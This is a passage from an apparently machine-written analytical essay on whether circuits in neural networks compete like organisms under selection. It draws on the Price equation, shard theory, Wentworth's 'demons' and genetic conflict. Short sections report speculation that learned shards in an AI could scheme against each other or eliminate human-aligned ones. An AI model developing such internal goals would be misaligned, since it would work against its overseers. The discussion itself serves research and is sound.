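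However, the rule concerns small changes at one moment, and the total effects can be very unequal. Suppose that a has reached 4 while b is still at 0. Removing a would raise b's gradient signal from 0.018 to 0.5, but removing b would have no effect on a. This is why gradient starvation looks one-sided. It may also help explain why the hybrid strategy in the coopetition experiments hindered in-context learning much more than in-context learning hindered the hybrid.

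### What optimisers and measurements change

Most networks are trained by methods other than gradient flow, and many of these use momentum, which adds part of the previous updates to the current one. The loss still acts on the two circuits reciprocally, as described above, but a weight can keep growing for a while after its gradient has changed sign. The two circuits can then overshoot and rise and fall in turn, although these oscillations die out if the learning rate is low enough.

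Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, on which AdamW is based, also divide each weight's update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. If b's gradients have been ten times smaller than a's, b takes a step ten times as large for the same gradient. A small increase in a then changes b's growth ten times as much as an equal increase in b changes a's. The two effects still have the same sign as long as the divisors stay fixed.

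Changes in the divisors can offset changes in the gradients. If a leading circuit slowly shrinks all of b's gradients by a factor of 28, b's divisor shrinks by about the same factor, and b hardly slows down. Adaptive optimisers should therefore weaken gradient starvation. They evidently do not always eliminate it, since changing the optimiser did not restore the neglected feature in the experiment with two crescents.

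How researchers measure strength also matters. A balanced two-layer circuit of strength w grows at the rate 2gw. If one such circuit is ten times as strong as another, a small increase in the weaker one's strength reduces the stronger one's growth rate ten times as much as the same increase in the stronger one would reduce the weaker one's. The two reductions are equal as a proportion of each circuit's strength.

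A poor measurement can even turn mutual suppression into an apparent predator–prey relation. Suppose two circuits, u and v, obey

du/dt = −u − 0.5v

dv/dt = −0.5u − 0.5v

Each slows the other at the same rate. Now imagine a researcher who measures the first circuit correctly, as x = u, but measures the second as what remains after subtracting the first, y = v − u. The equations for the measured quantities are

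dx/dt = −1.5x − 0.5y

dy/dt = 0.5x

On these measurements, x promotes the growth of y, while y suppresses x. The signs are now opposite, although the network has not changed. There are still no cycles, and both quantities fade to zero. Studies of grokking face this risk because Varma and colleagues measured the memorising circuit as a remainder.

The equations in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* cover only the circles' signals in the embedding and leave out the later layers. A pair of fitted coefficients with opposite signs would therefore not show that the network had more than one loss.

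### One payoff or several

Game theory can describe what a single loss implies about conflict. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) defines a game in which each player controls one group of weights and has its own loss, and all players follow their own gradients at once. A table called the game's Hessian records how each weight affects the gradient of every other weight. The paper splits this table into a symmetric part, where two weights affect each other's gradients equally, and an antisymmetric part, where the two effects are equal in size but opposite in sign.

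If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and the players' separate descents amount to descent on one function, called the potential. The simplest case is a common-interest game, where every player has the same loss and that loss is the potential. Circuits with separate weights that train on one loss form exactly such a game.

At the other extreme is a game with no symmetric part, such as one in which the first player controls x and minimises xy while the second controls y and minimises −xy. Their gradients give

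dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = x

The pair circles the origin forever, with x² + y² constant. Here the two effects do have opposite signs, as with predators and prey.

Generative adversarial networks are a practical example of training with separate losses. One network produces fake examples, such as pictures, and another learns to tell them from real ones. When the second network improves, the first network's loss rises. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that such systems may cycle instead of settling, and that no single number measures their progress. Most such games have both a symmetric and an antisymmetric part.

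A training objective can contain several terms and still be one loss in this sense. With cross-entropy plus weight decay, for example, every weight follows the gradient of the same sum. Payoffs are separate only if different weights follow the gradients of different losses.

The way the weights move is not enough to infer the players' losses. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, the first player controls x and minimises x² + y², while the second controls y and minimises −(x² + y²). Their losses are exact opposites, yet this is a potential game, with x² − y² as the potential. Each player's gradient depends only on its own variable, so neither player influences the other's movement.

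We can reinterpret the two-weight example in a similar way by assigning each weight a private loss, consisting of the shared cross-entropy plus the penalty on that weight alone. The gradients are the same as before, so both weights still settle at about 1.06, where each private loss is about 0.169. If one weight stayed at zero and the other supplied the whole margin of 2.13, the private loss of the weight at zero would be only 0.113. Each weight's private loss would therefore be lower if the other supplied the whole margin, much as each person may be better off if someone else pays for a public good. But this accounting is optional, and we could not decide whether to adopt it by measuring the updates.

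### Experts that compete under one loss

The history of the word "competition" in machine learning can mislead here. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained systems made of several small "expert" networks and a gating network that sets how much the system relies on each expert for a given input. They compared ways to score these systems.

Let d be the correct output, oᵢ the output of expert i, and pᵢ the share the gating network assigns to it. The first score blends the outputs and measures the error of the blend:

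E = (d − Σ pᵢ · oᵢ)²

The second measures each expert's error separately and then averages:

E = Σ pᵢ · (d − oᵢ)²

Suppose the correct output is 10, two experts give 6 and 12, and each has a share of one half. The blend is 9, which is too low, so the first score, which measures the blend's error, pushes both outputs up. The second expert's output moves from 12 to even further above 10, to compensate for the first expert's low output. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto use this kind of case to argue against averaging the predictors. Under the second score, which measures each expert's error separately, both experts move towards 10. The gating network also gives a larger share to the second expert, because its squared error of 4 is below the two experts' average of 10.

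Jacobs and colleagues describe the experts as cooperating under the blended score and competing under the separate one. Under this report's definition of competition, those labels are nearly reversed. Under the blended score, raising one expert's output reduces the upward push on the other, since both respond to the same remaining error. Under the separate score, one expert's output has no direct effect on the other's gradient. The experts affect each other only through the gating network, whose shares must add up to one. Jacobs and colleagues use "competition" to mean a contest over which expert handles each case.

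Circuits in an ordinary network add their logits together, so they resemble the blended experts. This can be called cooperation, because the circuits jointly produce one answer, or competition, because each leaves less error for the others to correct. Under either score, gradient descent minimises one shared loss, and no expert has an objective of its own.

In their experiments, Jacobs and colleagues used a third score that favours the leader more strongly:

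E = −log Σ pᵢ · exp(−(d − oᵢ)²/2)

This multiplies each expert's gradient by its share of the total likelihood. In the example with outputs of 6 and 12, the better expert gets a share of 99.75% and the worse one 0.25%, so the better expert's output changes about 200 times as fast as the worse one's. Under the separate score, the worse expert's output would change twice as fast as the better one's, because its error is larger.

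They tested the method on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, using systems of four or eight experts. All the experts started with equal shares and at first moved towards the same compromise. They specialised once some began to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other. By the end, the gating network used only two or three experts, and the rest had shares of practically zero on every case. The systems reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks (1,124 and 1,083, against 2,209 and 2,435), with the same accuracy on new speakers. A single loss can thus produce both a division of labour and what looks like the extinction of most competitors.

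### What natural selection requires

The argument so far shows that optimisation is enough to explain the competition. The same process may also be selection, depending on what selection means.

Biologists usually require variation, heredity and differential reproduction before they call a process natural selection. This means that individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some of the inherited differences must affect how many offspring an individual leaves. *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) uses a version by the biologist John Maynard Smith. In this version, a unit of evolution must multiply, with each copy able to make further copies. There must also be several kinds of unit, each producing its own kind, and the copying must sometimes be inexact. A mule is alive but does not qualify, because it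 cannot reproduce. Fire multiplies but does not qualify either, because a new flame does not inherit the particular features of the flame that lit it.

Circuits easily meet selection's requirement for variation. The circles in a random embedding start at different sizes, and memorising and generalising circuits differ in efficiency. The outcomes depend on these differences, so circuits also show differential success.

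The comparison with natural selection fails on heredity. When a circle's signal grows from 1 to 100, the network still contains one circle of that frequency, which has grown but has not reproduced. One could treat each training step as a generation, and the circle after the update as the child of the circle before it. But every parent would then have exactly one child, however well it did, and heredity would mean only persisting over time, which a growing crystal also does.

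Trained networks do contain near-copies, such as the duplicate neurons in Pinson's experiment. Those neurons were similar only because they had turned towards the same target. No neuron had copied its weights from another, so the duplicates are not an example of the inheritance that selection requires.

### Replicators, interactors and adaptations

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues in *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) that asking whether something is a unit of selection involves several questions. She distinguishes four roles that one entity may or may not combine. A replicator passes on its structure in copies. An interactor meets its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators more successful than others. In a herd of deer, the genes for speed are replicators and the fast deer are interactors. The other two roles are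 the beneficiary of selection and the entity that carries the resulting adaptations.

Lloyd also distinguishes two meanings of adaptation. In the first, an adaptation is any trait that selection favoured. Dark peppered moths already existed when soot darkened the trees of industrial England, and selection made them more common, so their colour is an adaptation only in this sense. In the second, which Lloyd calls the engineering sense, selection accumulates many small changes to produce a trait beyond anything in the ancestral population, as it did with the beaks of Darwin's finches.

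| Role | Memorising circuit | Fourier circle |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | No, because it makes no copies | No, for the same reason |
| Interactor | Doubtful, because each stored answer depends on its own example | Partly, because its parts must align with one another |
| Adaptation as something selection favoured | Weak case, because training writes the answers in directly | Good case, because the circle was present at the start and outgrew others |
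| Adaptation in the engineering sense | Well fitted to the training set, but not through accumulated selection | Well fitted to the task, but not through accumulated selection |
| Beneficiary | Depends on whether a circuit can gain anything | Depends on the same question |

Strictly, neither can be an interactor, because the definition refers to replication. The table uses a looser definition, in which an interactor is something whose interaction with its environment affects how much it grows. The environment here is the training examples and the other circuits.

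On that version, the memorising circuit seems to be a collection of stored answers rather than a single unit. If a researcher removed one example from the training set, weight decay would erase the answer stored for it and could leave the others intact. Each answer then survives or disappears separately, unless the answers share weights.

A Fourier circle is more cohesive. It needs both a sine and a cosine component, and its input and output phases must match, so these parts raise or lower the loss together. But several circles must work together, so the benefit of keeping one depends on which others are present. This is some reason to treat the whole set as the interactor.

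The circle also illustrates the two meanings of adaptation. The surviving frequencies already existed before training and came to predominate, like the dark moths. But the trained circle is much more regular than the faint one in the random embedding, which makes it more like the finch's beak. This similarity is only in the result, because finches acquired their beaks through some variants leaving more descendants than others, whereas gradient descent calculates how to change each weight to reduce the loss, without needing to produce a worse circle and discard it.

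This need not prevent a circuit from having a function. Some philosophers hold that a thing's function is the past effect that explains why it is still there. In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, Garson (2012) argues that something can acquire a function in this sense without natural selection over evolutionary time, contrary to a common assumption. For example, the brain structures that support reading have functions too recent to have evolved. A circle that persists because it lowered the loss might then have the function of adding numbers, even though it has no ancestors.

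The beneficiary is the hardest role to assign, and later work gives it less prominence. In *Units of Selection*, Suárez and Lloyd name at least three roles, but the three they list do not include the beneficiary.

### Growth in proportion to size

The best formal argument for selection comes from the way circuits with several layers grow. In population biology, the replicator equation describes how the share qᵢ of each type changes:

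dqᵢ/dt = qᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Here rᵢ is the growth rate of type i per individual, and r̄ is the average of these rates over the population. A type's share increases if the type grows faster than average.

Balanced two-layer circuits obey this equation exactly. With weight decay of strength α, the strength of circuit i changes at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = 2(gᵢ − α) · wᵢ

so its growth rate per unit of strength is rᵢ = 2(gᵢ − α). Dividing each strength by the total gives its share, and differentiating that share gives the replicator equation. The gradient signal plays the part of a birth rate and weight decay that of a death rate.

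The equation shows how an overtaking circuit can go unnoticed. Suppose a generalising circuit makes up 1% of the total strength, and its growth rate exceeds the memorising circuit's by a constant 0.001 per step. It needs about 2,400 steps to reach 10%, and another 2,200 to reach 50%. It therefore stays below 10% for about half of that time, even though its growth advantage never changes.

However, the match depends on the network's depth. With one layer, a small circuit grows faster in proportion to its size than a large one that receives the same signal. With three layers, being larger is itself an advantage, and a circuit eight times as strong as its rival grows twice as fast in proportion to its size when both receive the same signal. The circuits also don't fill a population of limited size. Their shares add up to one because we divided by the total norm, which training does not fix.

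Something can grow in proportion to its size without reproducing, as money in a savings account does. Fernando and colleagues discuss a proposal by the neuroscientist Paul Adams that a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, replicates when it grows stronger. They object that copies in evolution normally separate, so that one can change while the other keeps the version that worked. A circuit that doubles its weights does not produce a second copy that could change while the original stays the same.

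Fernando and Szathmáry showed that Oja's rule, a standard rule for synaptic learning, has practically the same form as an equation for replicating molecules. The match holds only for a peculiar choice of parameters, in which mutation rates are as large as the rates of accurate copying. They add that nothing replicates when a computer solves the equation. The equation describes how concentrations would change if replicators existed, and other processes can follow it too.

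### The Price equation applied to learning

A more general argument starts from an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. Let z be some property, such as accuracy, and let w be each unit's growth relative to the average. The average of z changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

The first term is the covariance between growth and the property. It measures how much the property's average changes because units with more of the property increase their share. The second term, an average weighted by growth, measures how much the property's average changes because the units themselves change.

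Suppose a memorising circuit makes up 90% of a network's total strength and a generalising circuit 10%. Their accuracies on unseen cases are 0 and 0.5, so the average, weighted by strength, is 0.05. The memorising circuit then halves in strength, while the generalising circuit doubles in strength and improves its accuracy to 0.8. The generalising circuit's share is now 31%, and the average accuracy is 0.246. The average has risen by 0.196, of which 0.104 comes from the change in shares and 0.092 from the generalising circuit's improved accuracy.

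This division is useful for thinking about training because it separates two changes that the word "competition" can cover. A circuit may gain on others, and it may also become a better circuit. In a network, the same gradient causes both changes, but only the gain on others belongs to the selection term. Fernando and colleagues note that the second term can include changes imposed from outside, and that adaptations arise by selection when the selection term is large compared with the second.

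Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the idea to learning algorithms in general. Starting from the Price equation, Frank derives

Δθ = M · f + b + ξ

where θ is a list of parameters. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M is a table that rescales the force in different directions, b covers influences such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, θ contains the average traits of a population, and M records how much those traits vary and vary together. In plain gradient descent, M is simply the learning rate, applied equally in every direction.

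The initial weights limit the growth of some circuits much as genetic variation limits a population's response to selection. A population with no variation in a trait cannot respond to selection on that trait, because the corresponding entry of M is zero. Similarly, a two-layer circuit whose weights are both zero cannot grow, however useful it would be.

But Frank's law cannot show that training is natural selection. Frank states that it is at first only a way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. The law describes updates to a single list of parameters as well as to the average of a population, because the size of the update depends only on M, f and the other terms. Fitting the law is therefore no evidence that a population exists. Fernando and colleagues quote a passage saying that Price told a friend his equation applied to choosing a radio station by turning a dial.

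Circuits are also at a different level from the things that compete under selection. In Frank's comparison, a network's weights correspond to the traits of organisms, and alternative versions of the whole network correspond to the organisms. Some algorithms do use such a population. CMA-ES, for example, samples many variants of a parameter list, ranks them by performance and moves the average towards the best. The candidates are complete settings of the parameters, whereas a circuit would be more like an eye or a wing than a whole animal.

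Frank's distinction between describing and deducing change helps us judge the phrase "survival of the fittest". If fitness is just the ratio of a unit's later share to its earlier one, the fittest units grow most by definition. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* avoids this circularity by measuring fitness in advance, from each circle's initial signal and its early change, and then checking which circles survive.

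### Selection without copies in the brain

Neuroscientists had a similar dispute decades earlier. In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), Gerald Edelman proposed that the brain starts with a varied set of neuronal groups, and that experience strengthens the groups that respond best. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, could find no worthwhile analogy with natural selection, but the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod thought it was sound.

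Fernando and colleagues argue that people meant different things by "selection". Edelman's groups of neurons fit Price's broad definition, which covers any process that makes the amounts of different things depend on their properties. They do not fit Maynard Smith's definition because they never reproduce, so the paper calls the theory selectionist but not Darwinian.

The same conclusion applies to circuits. The closest parallel may be Jean-Pierre Changeux's theory that the developing brain forms more connections than it needs and then keeps the useful ones. Fernando and colleagues call this a one-shot game because one period of growth leads to one period of pruning. A network trained on modular addition follows a similar course, starting with many circles and ending with a few. The survivors do not produce new variants for a second round.

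Crick allowed that a theory could legitimately speak of selecting synapses, but added that this would describe "almost all the theories of neural nets". His remark suggests that this broad sense of selection establishes little. If it only requires strengthening some connections and weakening others, then any network that learns undergoes selection.

Fernando and colleagues think the distinction matters in practice. They classify a model in which synapses randomly vary their behaviour and keep what earns a reward as stochastic gradient ascent, a kind of hill-climbing. Darwinian replicators can search differently, because a good solution can pass information to other members of the population. The researchers consider this the most powerful way to search a very large space when only a few possibilities can be tried. It is uncertain whether real brains do anything like this, but *Breeding novel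 solutions in the brain* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017) models how they might.

### Do the two descriptions exclude each other?

Training can be both selection, in the broad sense, and the minimisation of one loss. The replicator equation for two-layer circuits was derived from gradient descent on a single loss. In that equation, the "fitness" of each circuit is the rate at which strengthening it would lower the loss, minus its weight decay. In Frank's more general version of this link, selection changes the shares in a population in the direction that improves performance most for a given distance, if distance is measured in a way that suits proportions.

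The disagreement is about where fitness comes from. Under a single loss, every circuit's fitness derives from the same function, so the circuits' effects on one another must be reciprocal. Natural selection doesn't require this, because a fox and a rabbit each have their own reproductive success, and what raises one can lower the other. The claim that circuits conflict the way foxes and rabbits do goes further than the claim that selection occurs, and it is false for plain gradient descent.

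Genes make the contrast sharper. Some genes spread through a population even though they harm the organisms that carry them, because they get into more than their fair share of the offspring. A circuit under gradient flow has no equivalent route to success. With two circuits, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −(∂L/∂a)² − (∂L/∂b)²

Neither term can be positive, so the change in each circuit either lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Momentum, adaptive optimisers and large steps can produce temporary exceptions, but all the circuits are still trained on the same loss.

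The guarantee covers only the loss that training minimises. A memorising circuit can grow because it fits the training set, even if it worsens the network's answers to unseen cases. Someone who wants the network to generalise may see such a circuit as a parasite, although every step of its growth reduced the training loss.

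## Do circuits have interests of their own?

A parasite benefits from its host, so a memorising circuit is literally a parasite only if it benefits from growing. Its weights get larger, but that alone doesn't show a benefit, since a snowball also gets larger as it rolls downhill. Whether a circuit can benefit from anything depends on what we mean by an interest.

### Three senses of interest

In the weakest sense, a unit's interests are whatever helps it persist. A memorising circuit has an as-if interest in a small training set, because memorising is the more efficient solution when the training set is small. Researchers can establish this by identifying the circuit and finding out what makes it grow or shrink, without having to find anything inside it that represents the training set or its own survival.

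A unit has a functional interest if it represents an outcome and adjusts its behavior to reach that outcome. Evidence for this has to come from interventions. If an experimenter blocks the unit's usual route to the outcome, the unit should reach it another way. If the experimenter changes which outcome the unit represents, its behavior should shift toward the new one.

A unit has an interest in the welfare sense if things can go better or worse for the unit itself. Some philosophers think this requires a capacity for pleasure or suffering, and others think that having desires is enough. A functional interest is not enough to establish a welfare interest. A chess program represents checkmate and adjusts its moves to reach it, but few people think that losing is bad for the program.

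A circuit's growth during training is poor evidence of its welfare. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, the neuron contributes the same amount to the output on every input. Yet if both sets of weights started with a length of 1, the neuron's parameter norm rises from 1.41 to 2.06. If a larger norm were good for the neuron, we could make it better off without changing anything it does.

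The three senses give different answers for three kinds of unit:

| Sense | Memorising circuit | Induction head | Shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-if | Persists if the training set is small enough | Persists if the training data contain repeated patterns | Persists if the behaviour it favours keeps leading to reinforcement |
| Functional | No sign of it, since training fixes each stored answer | Doubtful, since it finds a pattern but does not check the result | Not for a reflex, but possible for a shard that plans |
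| Welfare | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

The induction head is the least obvious case. It applies the same fixed matching operation wherever the earlier pattern appears. If the pattern moves from position 10 to position 50, the head attends to position 50, which looks like adjusting its means to an end. But the head has no second method to fall back on when it copies the wrong word. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small come a little closer to adjusting means, because they copy the right name after an experimenter disables the usual heads. But that flexibility belongs to a larger group of heads, and fixed connections between them could explain it.

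### How reinforcement builds shards

Shard theory is the best-known account in which learned parts of a mind seem to have aims of their own. CHAI gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The person's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence on what the person does in similar situations.

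*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) describes the process in a newborn baby. The baby moves more or less at random until a lollipop touches its tongue. Hardwired circuits detect the sugar and strengthen whatever computations were running in, say, the past 30 seconds but not just before that. One of these makes the baby reach for red discs. The next time a red disc appears, this computation is more likely to run, and if it leads to more sugar, it is strengthened again. If crying brings the lollipop into view, reinforcement also strengthens the crying, and the two behaviours join into a chain.

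This crude rule also strengthens accidental movements, but they don't reliably lead to sugar, so the strengthening doesn't accumulate in the same way. The reaching shard has an as-if interest in red discs that turn out to be lollipops. Udell treats such simple shards as behavioural sequences that an observation triggers, and does not credit them with planning.

Shard theorists also say that active shards "bid" for plans. A juice shard might bring a memory of juice to mind because doing so has often led to plans that ended with juice. The shard only has to repeat an activity that reinforcement has strengthened, so it doesn't need to know what it wants, as a bidder in an auction would. The theory doesn't specify what form the bids take or how a planner combines them. In a neural network, the simplest version would be for each shard to add to the logits of particular actions.

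A network might not contain separate shards that compete to determine its actions. It might instead interpret the situation first and then propose a single action, in which case any competition would be between interpretations. Or its parts might be so intertwined that each update slightly changes every behaviour.

### Is a shard an agent?

In subagent models, a mind consists of several agents, each with its own utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. By contrast, the shards in shard theory can be inactive most of the time, need not have consistent preferences and by default do no planning. Some subagent models also include parts that act from habit, so the difference is not always sharp. Shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, so it is hard to test whether a particular shard is an agent.

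Udell goes further, claiming that large shards can become intelligent enough to scheme against each other and negotiate. In one example, a person turns down a place at a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more egotistical. Udell argues that law school would strengthen the person's egotistical shard, so the other shards steer the person away while they still can. Udell gives the same explanation for why people avoid heroin even though they know it would be intensely rewarding.

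A reader commenting on Udell's post asked what would stop the non-human shards in an AI system from eliminating the human ones. The reply was that only the human shards "fighting for their own interests" would. This goes beyond the as-if sense of interests, because each shard would have to represent a future in which it had less influence and act to avoid it.

Another reader pointed out that the law school and heroin examples do not require negotiation. Several shards that individually cannot think strategically might together form a single agent that can. That agent would avoid law school because it would stop pursuing its present goals if they changed. Both accounts predict the same choice. Udell adds that perfect negotiation between shards would resemble maximising one blended utility function. The better any negotiation works, the harder it is to distinguish from a single agent with several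 goals.

Shard theory also has a version without discrete shards. Suppose reinforcement learning trains a network with three layers. We can call the whole network one agent, or call each layer an agent that passes messages to the next, and the updates will be the same. Treating the layers as separate agents becomes more informative if each layer handles a different task and learns only from rewards for that task. Real networks don't specialise so neatly, so this version replaces discrete shards with a continuous distribution of possible internal agents, in which shards are the dense regions.

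If we can redraw the boundaries between circuits without changing the updates, it is difficult to say whose interests are at stake. To count interests, we need some further reason to prefer one way of dividing the network. Specialisation could provide one, but only to the extent that the network is specialised.

### Disagreeing about an action and competing in training

Two shards that promote different actions conflict when the network selects an action. Discussions of shards often conflate this conflict with competition during training, but either can occur without the other.

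Suppose a network must choose left or right and has two circuits. Circuit a responds to a red light and pushes towards left, and circuit b responds to a blue light and pushes towards right. In training, only one light is on at a time, and the correct answer is always the direction that light's circuit favours. Neither circuit affects the other's gradient signal, so they do not compete during training. But if each reaches a strength of 3 and both lights then come on together, the circuits conflict completely. Their scores cancel, and the network chooses each direction half the time.

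The two-weight example shows the reverse. Both weights always push the output toward the correct answer, yet each slows the other's growth.

Disagreement can even help a circuit grow. Suppose some training examples have both lights on, with left as the correct answer. The margin is then a − b. If a = 1, raising b from 0 to 1 reduces the margin to zero and increases the gradient signal for a from 0.27 to 0.5. Circuit b makes the network's answers worse on these examples, which leaves more error for a to correct.

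### When behaviour shapes the training data

Reinforcement learning connects competition to interests more directly. Udell treats supervised learning as the special case in which a model's outputs do not affect what it observes later. In reinforcement learning they usually do, so a circuit that steers behaviour also influences which experiences will strengthen or weaken it.

Suppose that an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. Door A gives a reward of 1 and door B gives 2. If m is B's score minus A's, the agent chooses B with probability σ(m), and its expected reward is 1 + σ(m). The slope of the expected reward, which is the signal for increasing B's score, is σ(m) · σ(−m). The table compares this with the signal from cross-entropy if a teacher simply labelled B as the correct answer:

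| B's score minus A's | Chance of choosing B | Signal from reward | Signal from a labelled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.0003 | 1.00 |

A confident mistake produces the strongest signal when answers are labelled, but almost none when the agent learns from rewards, because the agent hardly ever opens door B and so has little chance to learn that B is better. A circuit that favours A can therefore hold back a better circuit for a long time. In supervised gradient starvation, by contrast, the leading circuit deprives a competing circuit of signal only on examples that the leading circuit already answers correctly.

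The circuit for door A doesn't have to represent door B or its own future, so it only acts as if it had an interest. The feedback doesn't by itself break the rule that circuits affect each other's growth equally, because the exact gradient of expected reward already accounts for how behaviour changes the data. If the agent follows this gradient in small enough steps, the expected reward never falls.

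A cruder learning rule can break both guarantees. Suppose that whichever shard determines the action grows in proportion to the reward that follows. If the shards have strengths a and b, and the agent chooses A with probability σ(a − b), they grow on average at the rates

da/dt = 1 · σ(a − b)

db/dt = 2 · σ(b − a)

If a starts 1 ahead of b, it grows at a rate of 0.73 and b at 0.54, so a's lead widens even though B gives twice the reward. The average reward falls from 1.27 towards 1. If the lead had been less than about 0.69, b would have overtaken a. A small increase in a also slows b's growth twice as much as an equal increase in b slows a's. Under this rule, a shard can grow while making the agent less successful, which would not happen under gradient ascent on expected reward.

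Shard theory proposes a somewhat similar rule for the brain, in which reinforcement strengthens whatever was recently active. Standard policy-gradient methods, which follow estimates of the gradient of expected reward, avoid the problem because they raise a chosen action's score by less when the agent was already likely to choose it. On average, this cancels the advantage of being chosen often. Other methods can bring the problem back. For example, an agent that learns by imitating its own successful episodes treats them as fixed data, although its earlier behaviour determined which ones it collected.

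Some shard theorists expect planning to widen such advantages. A shard that favours health might steer a person away from a sweet shop, so the shard for sweets never activates and reinforcement never strengthens it. If this happens often, shards that plan should gradually take control from those that only react. A sceptic could accept that a mind becomes more coherent over time but doubt that one shard takes control from the others, since shards might also merge.

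### Demons in imperfect search

Wentworth (2020), in *Demons in Imperfect Search*, argues that something with goals of its own can emerge from an optimisation process because the process is flawed. Wentworth compares gradient descent to a ball rolling down a hilly surface with many dimensions. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so it can miss a steep drop behind a small bump. When two bumps push the ball in different directions, it ends up following one of them. Over time, it tends to travel beside bumps that steer it effectively, including away from other bumps. Wentworth calls the result a "demon", a twisting path between high walls that keeps the ball from descending quickly.

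The fable doesn't explain how a wall could grow, but Wentworth gives examples of something similar in other fields. In early chemistry, some molecules happened to raise or lower energy barriers in ways that produced more of the same molecules, and life eventually followed. In a company, managers may choose actions that make them look good, including changes to how the company evaluates managers. The company then becomes worse at distinguishing managers who look good from managers who make a profit.

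The molecules in these examples made copies, and managers certainly have interests, but a wall on a loss surface is a fact about what the loss would be at nearby weights. It is not a circuit, and it does not gain the energy that the ball loses.

Readers raised similar doubts. One asked how a demon differs from an ordinary local minimum, where gradient descent gets stuck. Wentworth replied that the important thing is a process that selects among bumps, which requires a surface where bumps that steer the ball now tend to keep steering it. Wentworth did not know exactly what properties the surface must have. A second reader objected that a self-reinforcing loop is not necessarily an optimiser. A third argued that an algorithm can always restart, so a demon can waste the algorithm's time but cannot steal from it as one organism steals from another.

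*Tessellating Hills* tested the idea by running gradient descent on a simple function. In outline, the loss was

L = −x₀ + ε · Σ xₙ · Sₙ(x)

where each Sₙ is a sum of waves that depend on all the variables, and ε is a constant. The search starts with every variable at zero, and the first term rewards it for increasing x₀. As another variable xₙ moves away from zero, it multiplies its own wave pattern, so the ridges in that pattern become taller. The post reports that such a pattern eventually became strong enough to trap the search in a valley and stop its progress.

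Part of this result may come from the algorithm, which took steps of a fixed length in the direction of the gradient, plus some noise. If the slope along x₀ is 1 and the combined slope in the other directions is 10, only about a tenth of each step is along x₀. Ordinary gradient descent would not reduce progress along x₀ in this way. But the waves also depend on x₀, so tall ridges could cancel the slope along x₀ under either method.

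The experiment supports the claim that a feedback loop can obstruct gradient descent. It does not show that the pattern represented anything, or that separate patterns competed for the search as the fable describes.

### Why genes can have conflicting interests

Wentworth also gives the example of genes that increase their own chance of being passed on, even if the species eventually dies out. Biologists often say that such genes have interests, but they mean this in the as-if sense, which doesn't require a gene to represent anything. Even so, they don't infer a conflict of interests from competition alone.

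*Unholy marriages and eternal triangles* distinguishes competition from conflict. Competition occurs within a category, such as between two versions of the same gene when a parent can pass only one to a given offspring. Conflict arises between parts of the genome that reach the next generation by different routes. Mitochondrial genes usually pass only through mothers, while most genes in the nucleus pass through both parents. A change that produced more daughters at the expense of sons could therefore help the mitochondrial genes and harm other genes in the same body.

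This source of conflict disappears when all genes reach the next generation by the same route. *Genetic conflict and the origin of multigene families* explains that all the genes in an asexual lineage share the fate of their host. Sexual reproduction allows segregation distorters, which are genes that interfere with the production of eggs or sperm so that more of the eggs or sperm carry the distorter.

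Genes that came from different parents can also conflict, because they have different chances of being present in the animal's relatives. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* describes how selection on maternal and paternal genes can favour different traits in the body they share. Suppose an animal can give up 1 unit of its own reproductive success to add 3 units to that of a half-sibling with the same mother but an unrelated father. A gene from the mother has a one in two chance of being in the half-sibling, so its expected benefit is 1.5 units, more than the loss. A gene from the father has almost no chance of being there, so its expected benefit is close to zero. For a gene of unknown origin, the average chance is one in four, so the expected benefit is 0.75 units, less than the loss.

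A gene also has to behave differently depending on which parent it came from. In *Intragroup and intragenomic conflict over chemical defense against predators*, genes that behave the same whatever their origin favour whatever best serves the individual's inclusive fitness, which counts effects on relatives as well as on the individual. When a gene's effect depends on its origin, the best level of chemical defence can differ between maternal and paternal genes. The paper describes this dependence in shorthand, as a gene that "knows itself" to be of maternal origin.

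Circuits trained by gradient descent on one loss resemble genes in an asexual lineage in that their updates all come from the same quantity. They can still displace each other, but that is closer to what *Unholy marriages and eternal triangles* calls competition than to conflict. The crude reinforcement rule in the door example creates something like separate routes, because each shard grows from the rewards that follow its own actions. Training different parts of a network on different losses does too. In these cases, the as-if interests of two circuits can diverge, but neither needs to represent an outcome or have any welfare.

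### Agents composed of other agents

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, define welfare for the parts of a network directly. They treat an agent as a probability distribution Pᵢ over possible outcomes and interpret the outcomes it considers likely as the ones it favours. The agent's welfare when outcome o occurs is log Pᵢ(o). Several agents combine into one by logarithmic pooling:

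P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · …

The weights β add up to one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An agent benefits from joining if its average welfare is higher when outcomes follow the pooled distribution than when they follow its own.

Take two agents that agree on the likeliest of three outcomes but disagree about the others, and combine them with equal weights:

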